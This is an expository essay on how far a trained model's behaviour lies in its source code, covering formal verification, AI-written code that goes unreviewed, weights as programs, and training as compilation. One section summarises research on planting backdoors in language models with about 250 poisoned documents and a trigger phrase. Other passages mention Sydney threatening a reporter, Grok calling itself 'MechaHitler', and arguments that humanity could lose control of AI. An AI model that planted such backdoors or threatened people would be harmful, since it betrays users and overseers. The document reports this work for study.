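Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 8,700 lines of C. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification found another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Later, a new request that combined existing ones took a day to design and write and up to a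 week to prove. A larger set of features took several months to write and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

If its assumptions hold, the proof guarantees that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or succumbs to a buffer overflow, an attack that writes past the end of a storage area. In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later added a proof that the machine code correctly implements the C, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

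The specification is harder to check, because no proof can show that it describes what users want. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say they proved only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is easier to reason about because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation. This is a good reply for a kernel, whose designers could define each request exactly, but it would help less with MYCIN, where an exact specification would have to define good medical advice.

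Few projects can devote 20 person-years to verifying 8,700 lines of code, but language models have greatly reduced the work that proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library while a testing service checks for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proved property is that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proof therefore covers more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, of which testing can try only a tiny fraction.

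The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs cover RISC-V machine code, so they would hold even if the compiler had made a mistake. However, most people run these libraries on other processors, which use different machine code, so for them the proofs are only indirect evidence unless a trustworthy compiler produced both versions from the same source code.

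In this project, software converted existing fuzz tests into theorems, so the specifications came indirectly from the people who had written the tests. This made it possible to cover 123 libraries, but it limited what the proofs establish. A fee function that returned 0 for every loan would pass, because it would never crash. Claude proved a stronger result about the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format, showing that it conforms to the format's published standard, in which people had already defined a correct result. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that "formally verified" can mean many different things, and the difference between these two results is a fair example.

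### Source code that people no longer read

Reading source code and proving things about it have traditionally depended on programmers who know the code because they or their colleagues wrote it, but that is changing quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

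To estimate AI's effect on output, the study compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study estimates that developers' own use of AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase came in months when output rose for everyone, and the data cannot show how much of that was due to AI.

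Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

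The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they call the measures coarse. Both could miss a backdoor or a rare fault. The data came from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may have moved more slowly.

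Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argues that it does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because a small, verified proof checker will reject any invalid proof. He is right about that, but checking the proof does not establish whether the theorem is the one people needed.

Language models often misstate the theorem to be proved. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from a company that sells verification, describes a test in which a model had to translate a deliberately false step into formal mathematics: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared `x` to be a natural number, but no natural power of 3 equals 5. This made the false statement provable, because in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. The article also cites an agent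 whose formal statements passed the computer's checks 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

Another approach is to keep people involved in writing the specification and automate the rest. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) did this for the software that encrypts messages in the Signal app. People guided an AI agent as it wrote the specifications, and other agents then worked on the proofs without human help. They produced about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read because a proof checker has accepted them. The result still depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's instructions, three times the length of seL4's C code. If those lines define the wrong property, the messages can be insecure even though every proof is valid.

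## Where a trained model's behaviour is stored

Reading source code, or proving things about it, works when the source code contains the rules that a program follows. A trained model's source code contains few of the rules that matter to its users. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A model's source code fixes its architecture, meaning which layers it has and what arithmetic they do, and its training procedure.
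2. The same code with different weights behaves differently.
3. Nobody chose the weights individually.

The first two premises are enough to show the conclusion, that reading the code does not tell you how the model behaves. The third distinguishes a trained model from the many ordinary programs that also read settings from a separate file, because somebody wrote that file and can explain it.

### The same code as AND and as OR

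A single neuron is enough to illustrate the second premise. This one has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0 and otherwise outputs 0. In Python:

```python
def neuron(x1, x2, w1, w2, b):
    return 1 if w1*x1 + w2*x2 + b > 0 else 0
```

Suppose a company uses this neuron to release payments. The first input is 1 if the manager has approved a payment, and the second is 1 if the accountant has. Both weights are 1. The table gives the total and the output for two biases.

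| Manager | Accountant | Bias −1.5 | Bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5, output 0 | −0.5, output 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5, output 0 | 0.5, output 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5, output 0 | 0.5, output 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5, output 1 | 1.5, output 1 |

With a bias of −1.5, the neuron computes AND, so the company pays only if both people approve. With a bias of −0.5, it computes OR, so either person can release the money alone. The Python code is the same in both cases, so an auditor with only that code could not tell which policy the company follows.

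The auditor could still learn from the code that some functions are beyond the neuron. Two binary inputs allow 16 possible functions, and with suitable weights the neuron can compute 14 of them. It cannot compute "exactly one of the two", for example. That function needs an output of 0 when both inputs are 0, so b can be at most 0. It also needs an output of 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be greater than 0. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then greater than 0, and since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is too. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but the function requires 0. This proof uses only the code and holds for any weights.

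Source code limits which functions a network can compute, and the weights determine which one it does compute. For large networks, the limits exclude very little. Even a two-layer network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired.

### From three numbers to 1.6 trillion

In general,

weights = training(code, data, random seed).

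The random seed is a number that starts a program's sequence of random numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence, and so the same starting weights.

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a complete example of code that trains a small language model and then runs it. It is a single file of 200 lines of Python, which one person can read in an hour or two. The training data are about 32,000 first names, and the tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name.

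The code sets the number of weights, which is 4,192. Each of the 27 tokens has a row of 16 numbers at the input and another at the output, which makes 864. Each of the 16 positions in a name also has a row of 16, which adds 256. The model's only layer contains the other 3,072. The program sets all the weights to small random numbers and takes 1,000 training steps, each on one name. The loss starts at about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 tokens, and falls to about 2.37. The program then prints twenty invented names, including "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

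Karpathy notes that the trained weights capture regularities such as "q" usually coming before "u" and names rarely having three consonants in a row. No line of the program mentions vowels, consonants or the letter "q". If someone replaces the names with a list of cities or Pokémon, the same 200 lines produce a model that invents names of that kind. The code does guarantee that no invented name has more than 16 letters, because the loop that generates letters stops at 16 regardless of the weights.

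*Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, AI Tutorial's annotated copy of the program with the seed set to 42, printed the same twenty names in the same order as Karpathy's own run. This is good evidence that the code, the data and the seed together determine the result, and it is also why some people regard the data as a model's real source code. But nobody could have predicted the name "kamon" from those three things without running the training.

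The imbalance between code and weights is much greater in a large model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese language model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights, which anyone can download. DeepSeek publishes them with a 76.3-kilobyte folder of inference code. The folder's four Python files have 1,686 lines, according to lzwjava's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Architecture and Code Overview*. *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture* puts the download at 865 gigabytes, about 11 million times the size of the inference code. The code also relies on much longer general libraries, but these do arithmetic for thousands of models and contain nothing specific to this one.

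DeepSeek also published V4 Pro Base, the same model before the later training that turns it into an assistant. DeepSeek lists both at 1.6 trillion weights, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) documents a single implementation that runs either. The base model continues documents, so it may respond to a question with more questions, as if it were completing a quiz, whereas the assistant answers it. A third version, tiny-random's *deepseek-v4*, is a smaller model for testing software, with the same design but random numbers as weights, and it runs like the others but produces nonsense.

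Inference software typically checks the number of weights it receives but not whether their values are good. Kimi K3 is an open model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The inference code would have accepted any 96 numbers in one array, but the published file contained 128, so the model would not load, as a user reported in *Fix A_log loading via checkpoint-side slice instead of resizing the model parameter*.

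### Who wrote each part of a deployed system

A chatbot or an AI agent consists of much more than inference software and weights. The table lists the parts of a typical system.

| Part | What it does | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and drivers | Run the other programs on the hardware | Programmers at chip makers and operating-system projects |
| General libraries | Do arithmetic on large arrays of numbers | Programmers, mostly outside the model's developer |
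| Inference software | Loads the weights and computes outputs | The developer or an outside project |
| Configuration file | Sets the number and size of the layers | The developer |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens | Programmers wrote the software; a program chose the list of tokens by counting which fragments are common |
| Weights | Determine how likely each next token is | Nobody; training set them |
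| Prompt format | Marks where each speaker's text begins | The developer |
| System prompt | Directs the model before the user's input | The operator |
| Sampling settings | Control how random the choice of tokens is | The developer or the operator |
| Filters | Block some inputs and outputs | Programmers wrote the simple ones; others are trained models with their own weights |
| Tools and agent software | Let the model search, run code or send messages | Programmers |
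| Input | Gives the model something to respond to | Users, and whoever wrote the files and web pages that the system reads |

Different organisations can supply the same part. For instance, the independent project vLLM has its own inference software for DeepSeek V4, with separate versions for NVIDIA and AMD chips. Language models now write much of the code that the table credits to programmers, but it is still source code that people can read and change.

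Although a system prompt is written in plain language and affects what the model does, it is an input, and the weights determine its effect. An instruction never to give medical advice can work on a trained assistant. If the weights were replaced with random numbers, the same instruction would change the output, but the output would still be nonsense.

### Are weights just data?

A programmer might reply that weights are only data that a program reads, like the loan records in a library's database. Nobody expects the source code of the library's software to contain those records, so it seems unfair to complain that a model's source code lacks the weights.

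But one program's data can be another program. A Python interpreter reads the library's fee rule as data, and studying the interpreter's own source code would not reveal that loans last 14 days. Weights play the same role for inference software. In the payment example, the numbers 1, 1 and −1.5 act as a very short program, and `neuron` is the interpreter that runs it. One way to tell whether data is acting as a program is to replace it and see whether the software still does the same job. The library's software does the same job when given other loan records, while inference software does a different job when given other weights.

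The code that runs a model resembles an interpreter only loosely. The statements in a Python program have defined effects and determine what the interpreter does next, whereas a forward pass carries out nearly the same multiplications and additions in the same order whatever the weights are. (DeepSeek V4 Pro is a partial exception, since some of its weights determine which groups of other weights it uses for each token.) Python is also a notation designed for people to read and write, which a model's billions of weights are not. An auditor who receives both the weights and the code has everything that determines the model's output for a given input, but how much of it the auditor can understand depends on how much researchers can read in weights.

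### Does it matter that the system is deterministic?

Machine instructions carry out everything a neural network does on a computer. If the weights, input, software and random seed are the same, and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order, the output will be the same. This is a good answer to the claim that a network does something beyond its computations.

Determinism does not help much with prediction. The seed in microgpt fixes the first invented name, but you have to run the program to find out what it is. The blogger segyges observes that no method of reading the training code will tell you which poem a large model will write. People can run the model on any input they choose, but there are too many inputs to try them all. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹¹ possible inputs of just 100 tokens. To control a model, people need general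 statements that hold for many inputs at once, such as "this neuron never triggers a payment without both approvals", and determinism does not provide them.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, suspects that such statements may often not exist for neural networks. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* he borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. A system is computationally irreducible if predicting what it will do takes as much computation as letting it run. Wolfram argues that machine learning finds whatever works, and that restricting it to what people can understand would make it much less powerful.

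Nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible in this sense, and not all of them can be, because the payment neuron is a network and "AND" describes it completely. A large network could have many parts with equally short descriptions and others with no short description, and only research on actual networks can show how many there are of each.

### Nobody can read all of Linux either

No one person understands all of the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines of source code. Yet the kernel is less opaque than a trained model's weights, so weights must differ from source code in some way other than being too large for anyone to read in full.

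People rarely need to know more about Linux than why it did one particular thing, and they can usually find that out by searching for an error message, reading the function that produces it and following the calls from there. Programmers divided the kernel into named parts with separate purposes to make this possible. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, contrasts ordinary software with AI in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. When ordinary software misbehaves, its creators can usually trace the fault to something they wrote and correct it. But when Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened a reporter in 2023, no line of its code set "threaten reporters" to true.

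Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, give another example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, contained many numbers, and they write that its engineers could have explained what each one meant.

Even so, those engineers could not predict Deep Blue's moves. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew from the code that it searched for the position with the best score, and they knew what counted towards that score. So source code can be very informative about a program even when its individual outputs surprise its authors. The code of microgpt similarly shows that training adjusts the weights to predict the next letter, but it does not show what procedure the trained weights then use to make a prediction.

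The contrast with conventional software is one of degree, and it is shrinking. Companies now accept AI-written code that nobody has read, so some programs have no author who can explain them. Researchers have also traced a few faults inside trained models. For example, researchers at the lab Transluce found that a model's mistaken answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 was partly due to internal activity associated with dates and Bible verses, and that suppressing this activity corrected the answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

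### "Grown, not crafted"

In "Grown, Not Crafted", the second chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers understand and control the process that produces an AI but did not design the AI itself. Soares told Mounk that people give their instructions to the program that adjusts the numbers, whereas "the AI is the tuned numbers".

Their online supplement, *A Full Description of an LLM*, describes Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Llama has a list of 128,256 tokens and represents each with 16,384 numbers, so these numbers alone make up about 2.1 billion of the weights. No human told Llama what any token means. Soares took two minutes and four seconds to read out the first 32 numbers for the word "right". At that rate, reading all 16,384 would take more than 17 hours, and he says that he would still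 not know any more about what "right" means to Llama.

Many people who build AI models compare training to growing something. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits the comparison to his co-founder Chris Olah and gives the examples of a plant and a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but not the exact structure. The comparison fits in that nobody designed the result, but a developer can copy a model exactly, measure every weight and return it to last week's state, and a gardener can do none of these with a plant. Developers also choose the data and decide which answers earn a high score, so their work resembles breeding as much as gardening. Breeders could reliably control some traits of animals long before anyone knew about genes, so saying that a model is grown does not settle how much control its developers have.

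The thesis affects how people should judge an AI's failures. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this would be bad in one way if the developers had intended it, and in a different way if they had been aiming at something else and could not foresee the effect. They add that some incidents have both kinds of cause. An investigator could search ordinary software for an instruction to behave that way, but failing to find one for a model proves very little about what its developers intended.

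Few experts dispute that trained models are opaque. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. One of the firm's partners later acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim wasn't true.

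Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that by default humanity will lose control of any superhuman AI it builds, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), but others dispute this. Opacity alone cannot establish the conclusion, since a system that nobody understands may still be harmless. The argument also requires that trained systems pursue goals of their own, that those goals conflict with human survival, and that the systems be capable enough to win. Soares treats the first two as separate questions in his interview with Mounk. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work is regarded as dangerous by critics, object that the book offers very little empirical evidence for its case.

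Amodei, who runs a company that builds language models, accepts that nobody knows in detail why a model chooses the words it does, but he draws a different lesson from this than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he takes the risks seriously but criticizes people who called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, argues in *Bigger than a Blackbox* that deep learning is a "white box", because people know exactly how it works. Hill thinks it is a mistake to expect human concepts inside it. A network that recognizes dogs need not have a node for "wet nose", and people who recognize dogs may not be able to say which features they use either. Hill is right that unfamiliar features are not in themselves a mystery. But someone who relies on the network still needs to know whether it will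 recognize a dog against an unusual background, and a complete account of the arithmetic does not show this.

Ball is the most accepting of opacity. He agrees that people grow neural networks more than they design them, and compares them to markets and biological evolution, which also produce order that nobody planned. He doesn't consider this a flaw, and warns that regulations demanding perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well". He expects engineers to make networks fairly or perhaps even very predictable without ever being able to explain them fully. His view is plausible for systems whose mistakes people can notice and correct, which is how societies have learned to live with markets. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with AI that could devise strategies its creators never considered, and good results in earlier tests would be weaker evidence about such a system.

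## Whether training is a kind of compilation

Some programmers argue that a model does have source code, namely its training data, and that training is the compiler. They reason that although nobody writes a model's weights, hardly anyone writes machine code either. The best-known version of this idea is Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0*, from November 2017. In ordinary software, which he calls Software 1.0, a compiler turns human-written source code into a binary, or executable. In Software 2.0, the source code is usually a dataset that defines the desired behaviour, plus a network architecture whose weights have yet to be filled in. Training, he writes, "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the finished network.

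The analogy describes developers' work well. When a compiled program misbehaves, programmers change the source and compile again. When a network fails in rare cases, Karpathy writes, developers add labelled examples of those cases instead of writing code to correct the predictions. He expected most people on a team to grow and clean the data and a few to maintain the training code. The analogy also explains why someone with only the weights can run a model but cannot rebuild it with changes. This is one reason people disagree about what an open licence for a model should count as source.

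Source code gives people control for other reasons too, and training shares fewer of those.

| Question | Compiling C | Training a network |
|---|---|---|
| Does the input state the wanted behaviour? | Yes, wherever the language defines it | Only through examples and scores |
| Is there a meaning to preserve? | Yes, the language standard defines it | No, only a score to improve |
| Does the same input give the same output? | Usually, apart from details such as dates | Only if developers fix the seeds and the order of the arithmetic |
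| Can an author read the input and foresee the result? | Often | Only in outline |

### What the data specify

Each of the library's loan records pairs an input with the right answer. Suppose the records include 14-day loans without a fee and 16-day loans with one, but no 15-day loans. A limit of 14 days and a limit of 15 both fit these records, so a trained network could end up with either, whereas the C function specifies whether a 15-day loan incurs a fee.

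Most of a language model's training data is ordinary text, including the insults and errors that people have published, rather than questions paired with right answers. Such text specifies how people write, which differs from how developers want an assistant to behave. Later training comes closer to what they want, but it still works through examples of good answers and scores on tasks.

These gaps are harder to avoid than undefined behaviour in C, to which a defender of the analogy could compare them. The C compiler is also free to do anything when behaviour is undefined, but programmers can learn what the language leaves undefined and avoid it. Almost everything a user types into a chatbot falls outside the training examples, and developers train the model precisely so that it will cope with such inputs.

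A compiler's output can be wrong because the language standard defines what the source code means, and the compiled code must preserve that meaning. No standard defines which weights would be a correct translation of a dataset. Developers also do not want a network to reproduce every example. If the data include a fee that a clerk charged by mistake for a ten-day loan, a good network should ignore that record, whereas a compiler that skipped a line because it looked like a mistake would be broken. The training code specifies the arithmetic of each step exactly, so developers can check that training ran as written, but they cannot check that the weights are a correct translation of the data.

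### Why the same data can give different weights

For Karpathy's microgpt, the code, the data and the random seed appear to determine the weights. In a large training run, the weights also depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In the common 32-bit format, adding them in that order gives about 0.200000003, while adding 0.1 and 0.2 first,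 and then −0.1, gives about 0.200000018.

Developers usually train networks on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum into parts and add the parts in parallel. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that different chips split the same sum differently. Compilers also choose, differently for different chips, whether to compute a × b + c with one rounding or two, so two correct compilations of the same training code can produce different weights. The same seed also generates a different sequence of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

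These differences start in the last digit and grow, because each training step builds on the weights from the step before. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice with identical settings except for one starting weight, which they changed by the smallest possible amount. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training images, one copy was right on 41.27% of test images and the other on 30.85%, though both finished at about 90%.

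Models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Summers and Dinneen repeated the training 100 times, varying only the rounding differences from a fast arithmetic library, and pairs of models disagreed on 10.5% of the test images. When they varied the random starting weights instead, the figure was 10.7%. Two builds of an ordinary program may also differ in their bytes, but they usually behave the same way.

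The evidence on how much the random seed affects a language model is mixed. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) compared 50 training runs of models with up to 410 million weights and found that different seeds mostly led to very similar training, with a few outliers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the test scores of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly between seeds, even when the data came in the same order. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again across seeds late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Seeds may therefore matter less for the largest models.

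Developers can make training exactly repeatable if they accept slower runs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a deterministic mode, but its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 models deterministic from end to end. The slowdown can be small when a run is repeated on the same equipment. A comparison in *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists it as only 2% for NVIDIA's training software.

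Getting the same weights on different equipment is harder, but outsiders need this to check a developer's claims. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did it for Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every chip, rounds a × b + c once after the multiplication and again after the addition, and computes each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. Training was about five times slower than with optimized PyTorch. They published the data, the code, a copy of the weights from every hundredth step, and a short digital fingerprint for each of about 81,000 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a home computer and compare the result bit for bit. One person could not replay the whole run, so many auditors would have to share the work.

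Rhyner and colleagues reduced this overhead by making the order of addition irrelevant. They train with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a 32-bit sum can often hold every intermediate result without rounding. They measured this for 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplications, the main operation in a network. Their software, CertiSum, checks for it with little computation and calculates the remaining results by an exact but slower method. Training steps took 12% to 61% longer, and a model with eight billion weights came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips. That test lasted only 200 steps, far fewer than a full training run.

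If training is repeatable, outsiders can confirm that a model came from the code and data its developer declared, just as reproducible builds let them confirm that an executable came from its declared source code. Donaghy and colleagues overstate what this achieves when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The audit can reveal that a developer secretly used other data, but the auditor still has to work out how the declared data will affect the model.

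### A backdoor in the training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how much data an attacker must poison to plant a backdoor. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, with three seeds for each combination and some extra runs on half or double the usual text.

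Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The measure was perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly degraded.

With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing assistant to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from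 1,000 to 100,000.

In this respect the data do resemble source code. A malicious line works as well in a program of ten million lines as in one of a thousand. But a single line is enough, whereas poisoning the model took a minimum of somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, because each document changes the weights only slightly.

Reading training data also helps less than reading source code. A malicious line of code can be hard to spot, but a programmer who suspects it can work out its effect from the rules of the language. A reader who came across one of the poisoned documents would see text that turns into nonsense, as in a damaged file. Nothing in it would reveal that 249 others existed or that together they would give a model a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned to respond to a particular prompt that never appeared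 in its training data, so searching the data for that prompt would find nothing.

Attackers can also reach training data more easily than source code. Someone who wants to add a line to a company's program usually has to get it past the company's programmers, but developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attack is also harder to remove. Programmers can delete a bad line and recompile, usually within hours. To be sure of removing the effect of 250 documents, developers would have to train the model again without them. In one of the study's experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

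The study does not demonstrate a complete attack on a chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in this first stage survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

### Compiling a written specification into weights

In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) built the closest thing to a real compiler for learned weights. It starts from a written description of the wanted behaviour and is designed for tasks that are easy to describe but hard to reduce to rules, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. A program that looks for the word "today" would flag an email about the last day of a sale and miss one from a colleague whose document will not open an hour before a deadline.

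The system has three parts, all of them language models:

- The pseudo compiler, with four billion weights, rewrites the user's specification as a clear task description with a few examples. Zhang and colleagues use an existing model for this and do not train it.
- The second compiler, also with four billion weights, reads the specification and the rewritten version. In a single forward pass it produces an adapter, a set of about 38.5 million extra weights.
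- The interpreter, with only 0.6 billion weights, runs on the user's own computer. Its weights never change. For each task it loads the adapter and reads the rewritten description together with the user's input.

The second compiler sets the adapter's numbers by mixing ready-made blocks, 64 for each type of component in the interpreter, and calculates how much of each block to use in each layer. It learned to do this from ten million examples written by GPT-5.2, each with a specification, an input and the right output. The training program attached each adapter to the interpreter, measured the loss on the right output, and adjusted the compiler and the blocks to reduce it.

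Compiling a specification takes two to five seconds and produces a 23-megabyte file that works offline. On test specifications that the compiler had not seen, the interpreter's output matched the expected answer exactly 73.78% of the time. The same small model scored 9.84% when it received the task as an ordinary prompt, and a model more than 50 times its size scored 68.70%. Python programs that a language model wrote for the same tasks scored 35.81%. On 1,618 specifications from users of a public demonstration, the interpreter's score was lower, at 50.68%. Exact matching rejects right answers in the wrong format, so Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of these outputs by hand and judged 65 correct.

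Karpathy's analogy fits this system better than it fits ordinary training, because the input is a readable statement of the wanted behaviour and changing it leads to a new build. But the system lacks semantic preservation. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that an adapter does what its specification requires, and their results show that it often does not. CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler accepts, whereas the neural compiler produces an adapter for any text it receives and gives no warning when the adapter is wrong.

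English specifications have no exact meaning to preserve, which is part of the difficulty. But people who worked from 100 of the test specifications gave the expected output for 92 of them, and the other eight are too few to account for most of the system's errors.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can read the adapter, and compare this to the difficulty of inspecting a compiled binary. The comparison omits that unreadable binaries rarely trouble programmers because they can trust the compiler and read the source instead. A user of this system who reads only the specification will be wrong about what the program does in a large share of cases.

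*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) describes a follow-up method that spends more time on each function. Larger models write thousands of examples for a single specification, and a short training run then adjusts the adapter to fit them. On specifications where the fast compiler had produced no exact matches, the share of outputs that a language model judged correct rose from 22.4% to 83.6%, while compilation time rose from 3.5 to 50.9 seconds.

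Deng and colleagues advise anyone who needs guaranteed correctness to validate the outputs or keep ordinary code in control. In one of their demonstrations, a compiled function translates requests for an animated character, such as "jump twice, then dance", into a small language of actions, and ordinary code in the browser checks the result before moving the character. The function produced the expected actions for 43 of 44 test instructions. The browser code can reject an action that does not exist, but it would not catch a valid action that doesn't match the request, such as a dance when the user asked for a jump.

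## The compiled software that runs a model

People can debug the compiled software that runs a model in the same way as other software, but a bug in it can change the model's behaviour without changing any of the weights.

### From a model definition to processor instructions

Developers usually define a model in Python. With PyTorch, one layer of a network can be as short as

```python
y = relu(x @ W + b)
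```

This line multiplies the inputs `x` by the weights `W`, adds the biases `b` and applies ReLU. PyTorch can carry out the three operations one at a time, writing each intermediate result to memory and reading it back for the next. A deep learning compiler analyses more of the model at once and produces faster machine code.

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, works. The compiler first follows the program's bytecode and records the operations as a computation graph, which shows which results feed into which operations. For the line above, the graph is a chain of multiplication, addition and ReLU. The compiler then rewrites the graph, in particular through operator fusion, which merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results need not go through memory. Next, it generates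 low-level source code, in C++ for ordinary processors or in the Triton language for GPUs. GCC or Clang turns the C++ into machine code, and Triton has its own compiler. Programmers call the resulting GPU programs kernels, but they are unrelated to operating system kernels such as seL4.

The number format also affects the result. The 16-bit format bf16 takes half the memory of a 32-bit format but keeps only two or three significant digits. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 both round to about 0.4004 in bf16, so two tokens with different probabilities in a 32-bit format can tie in bf16.

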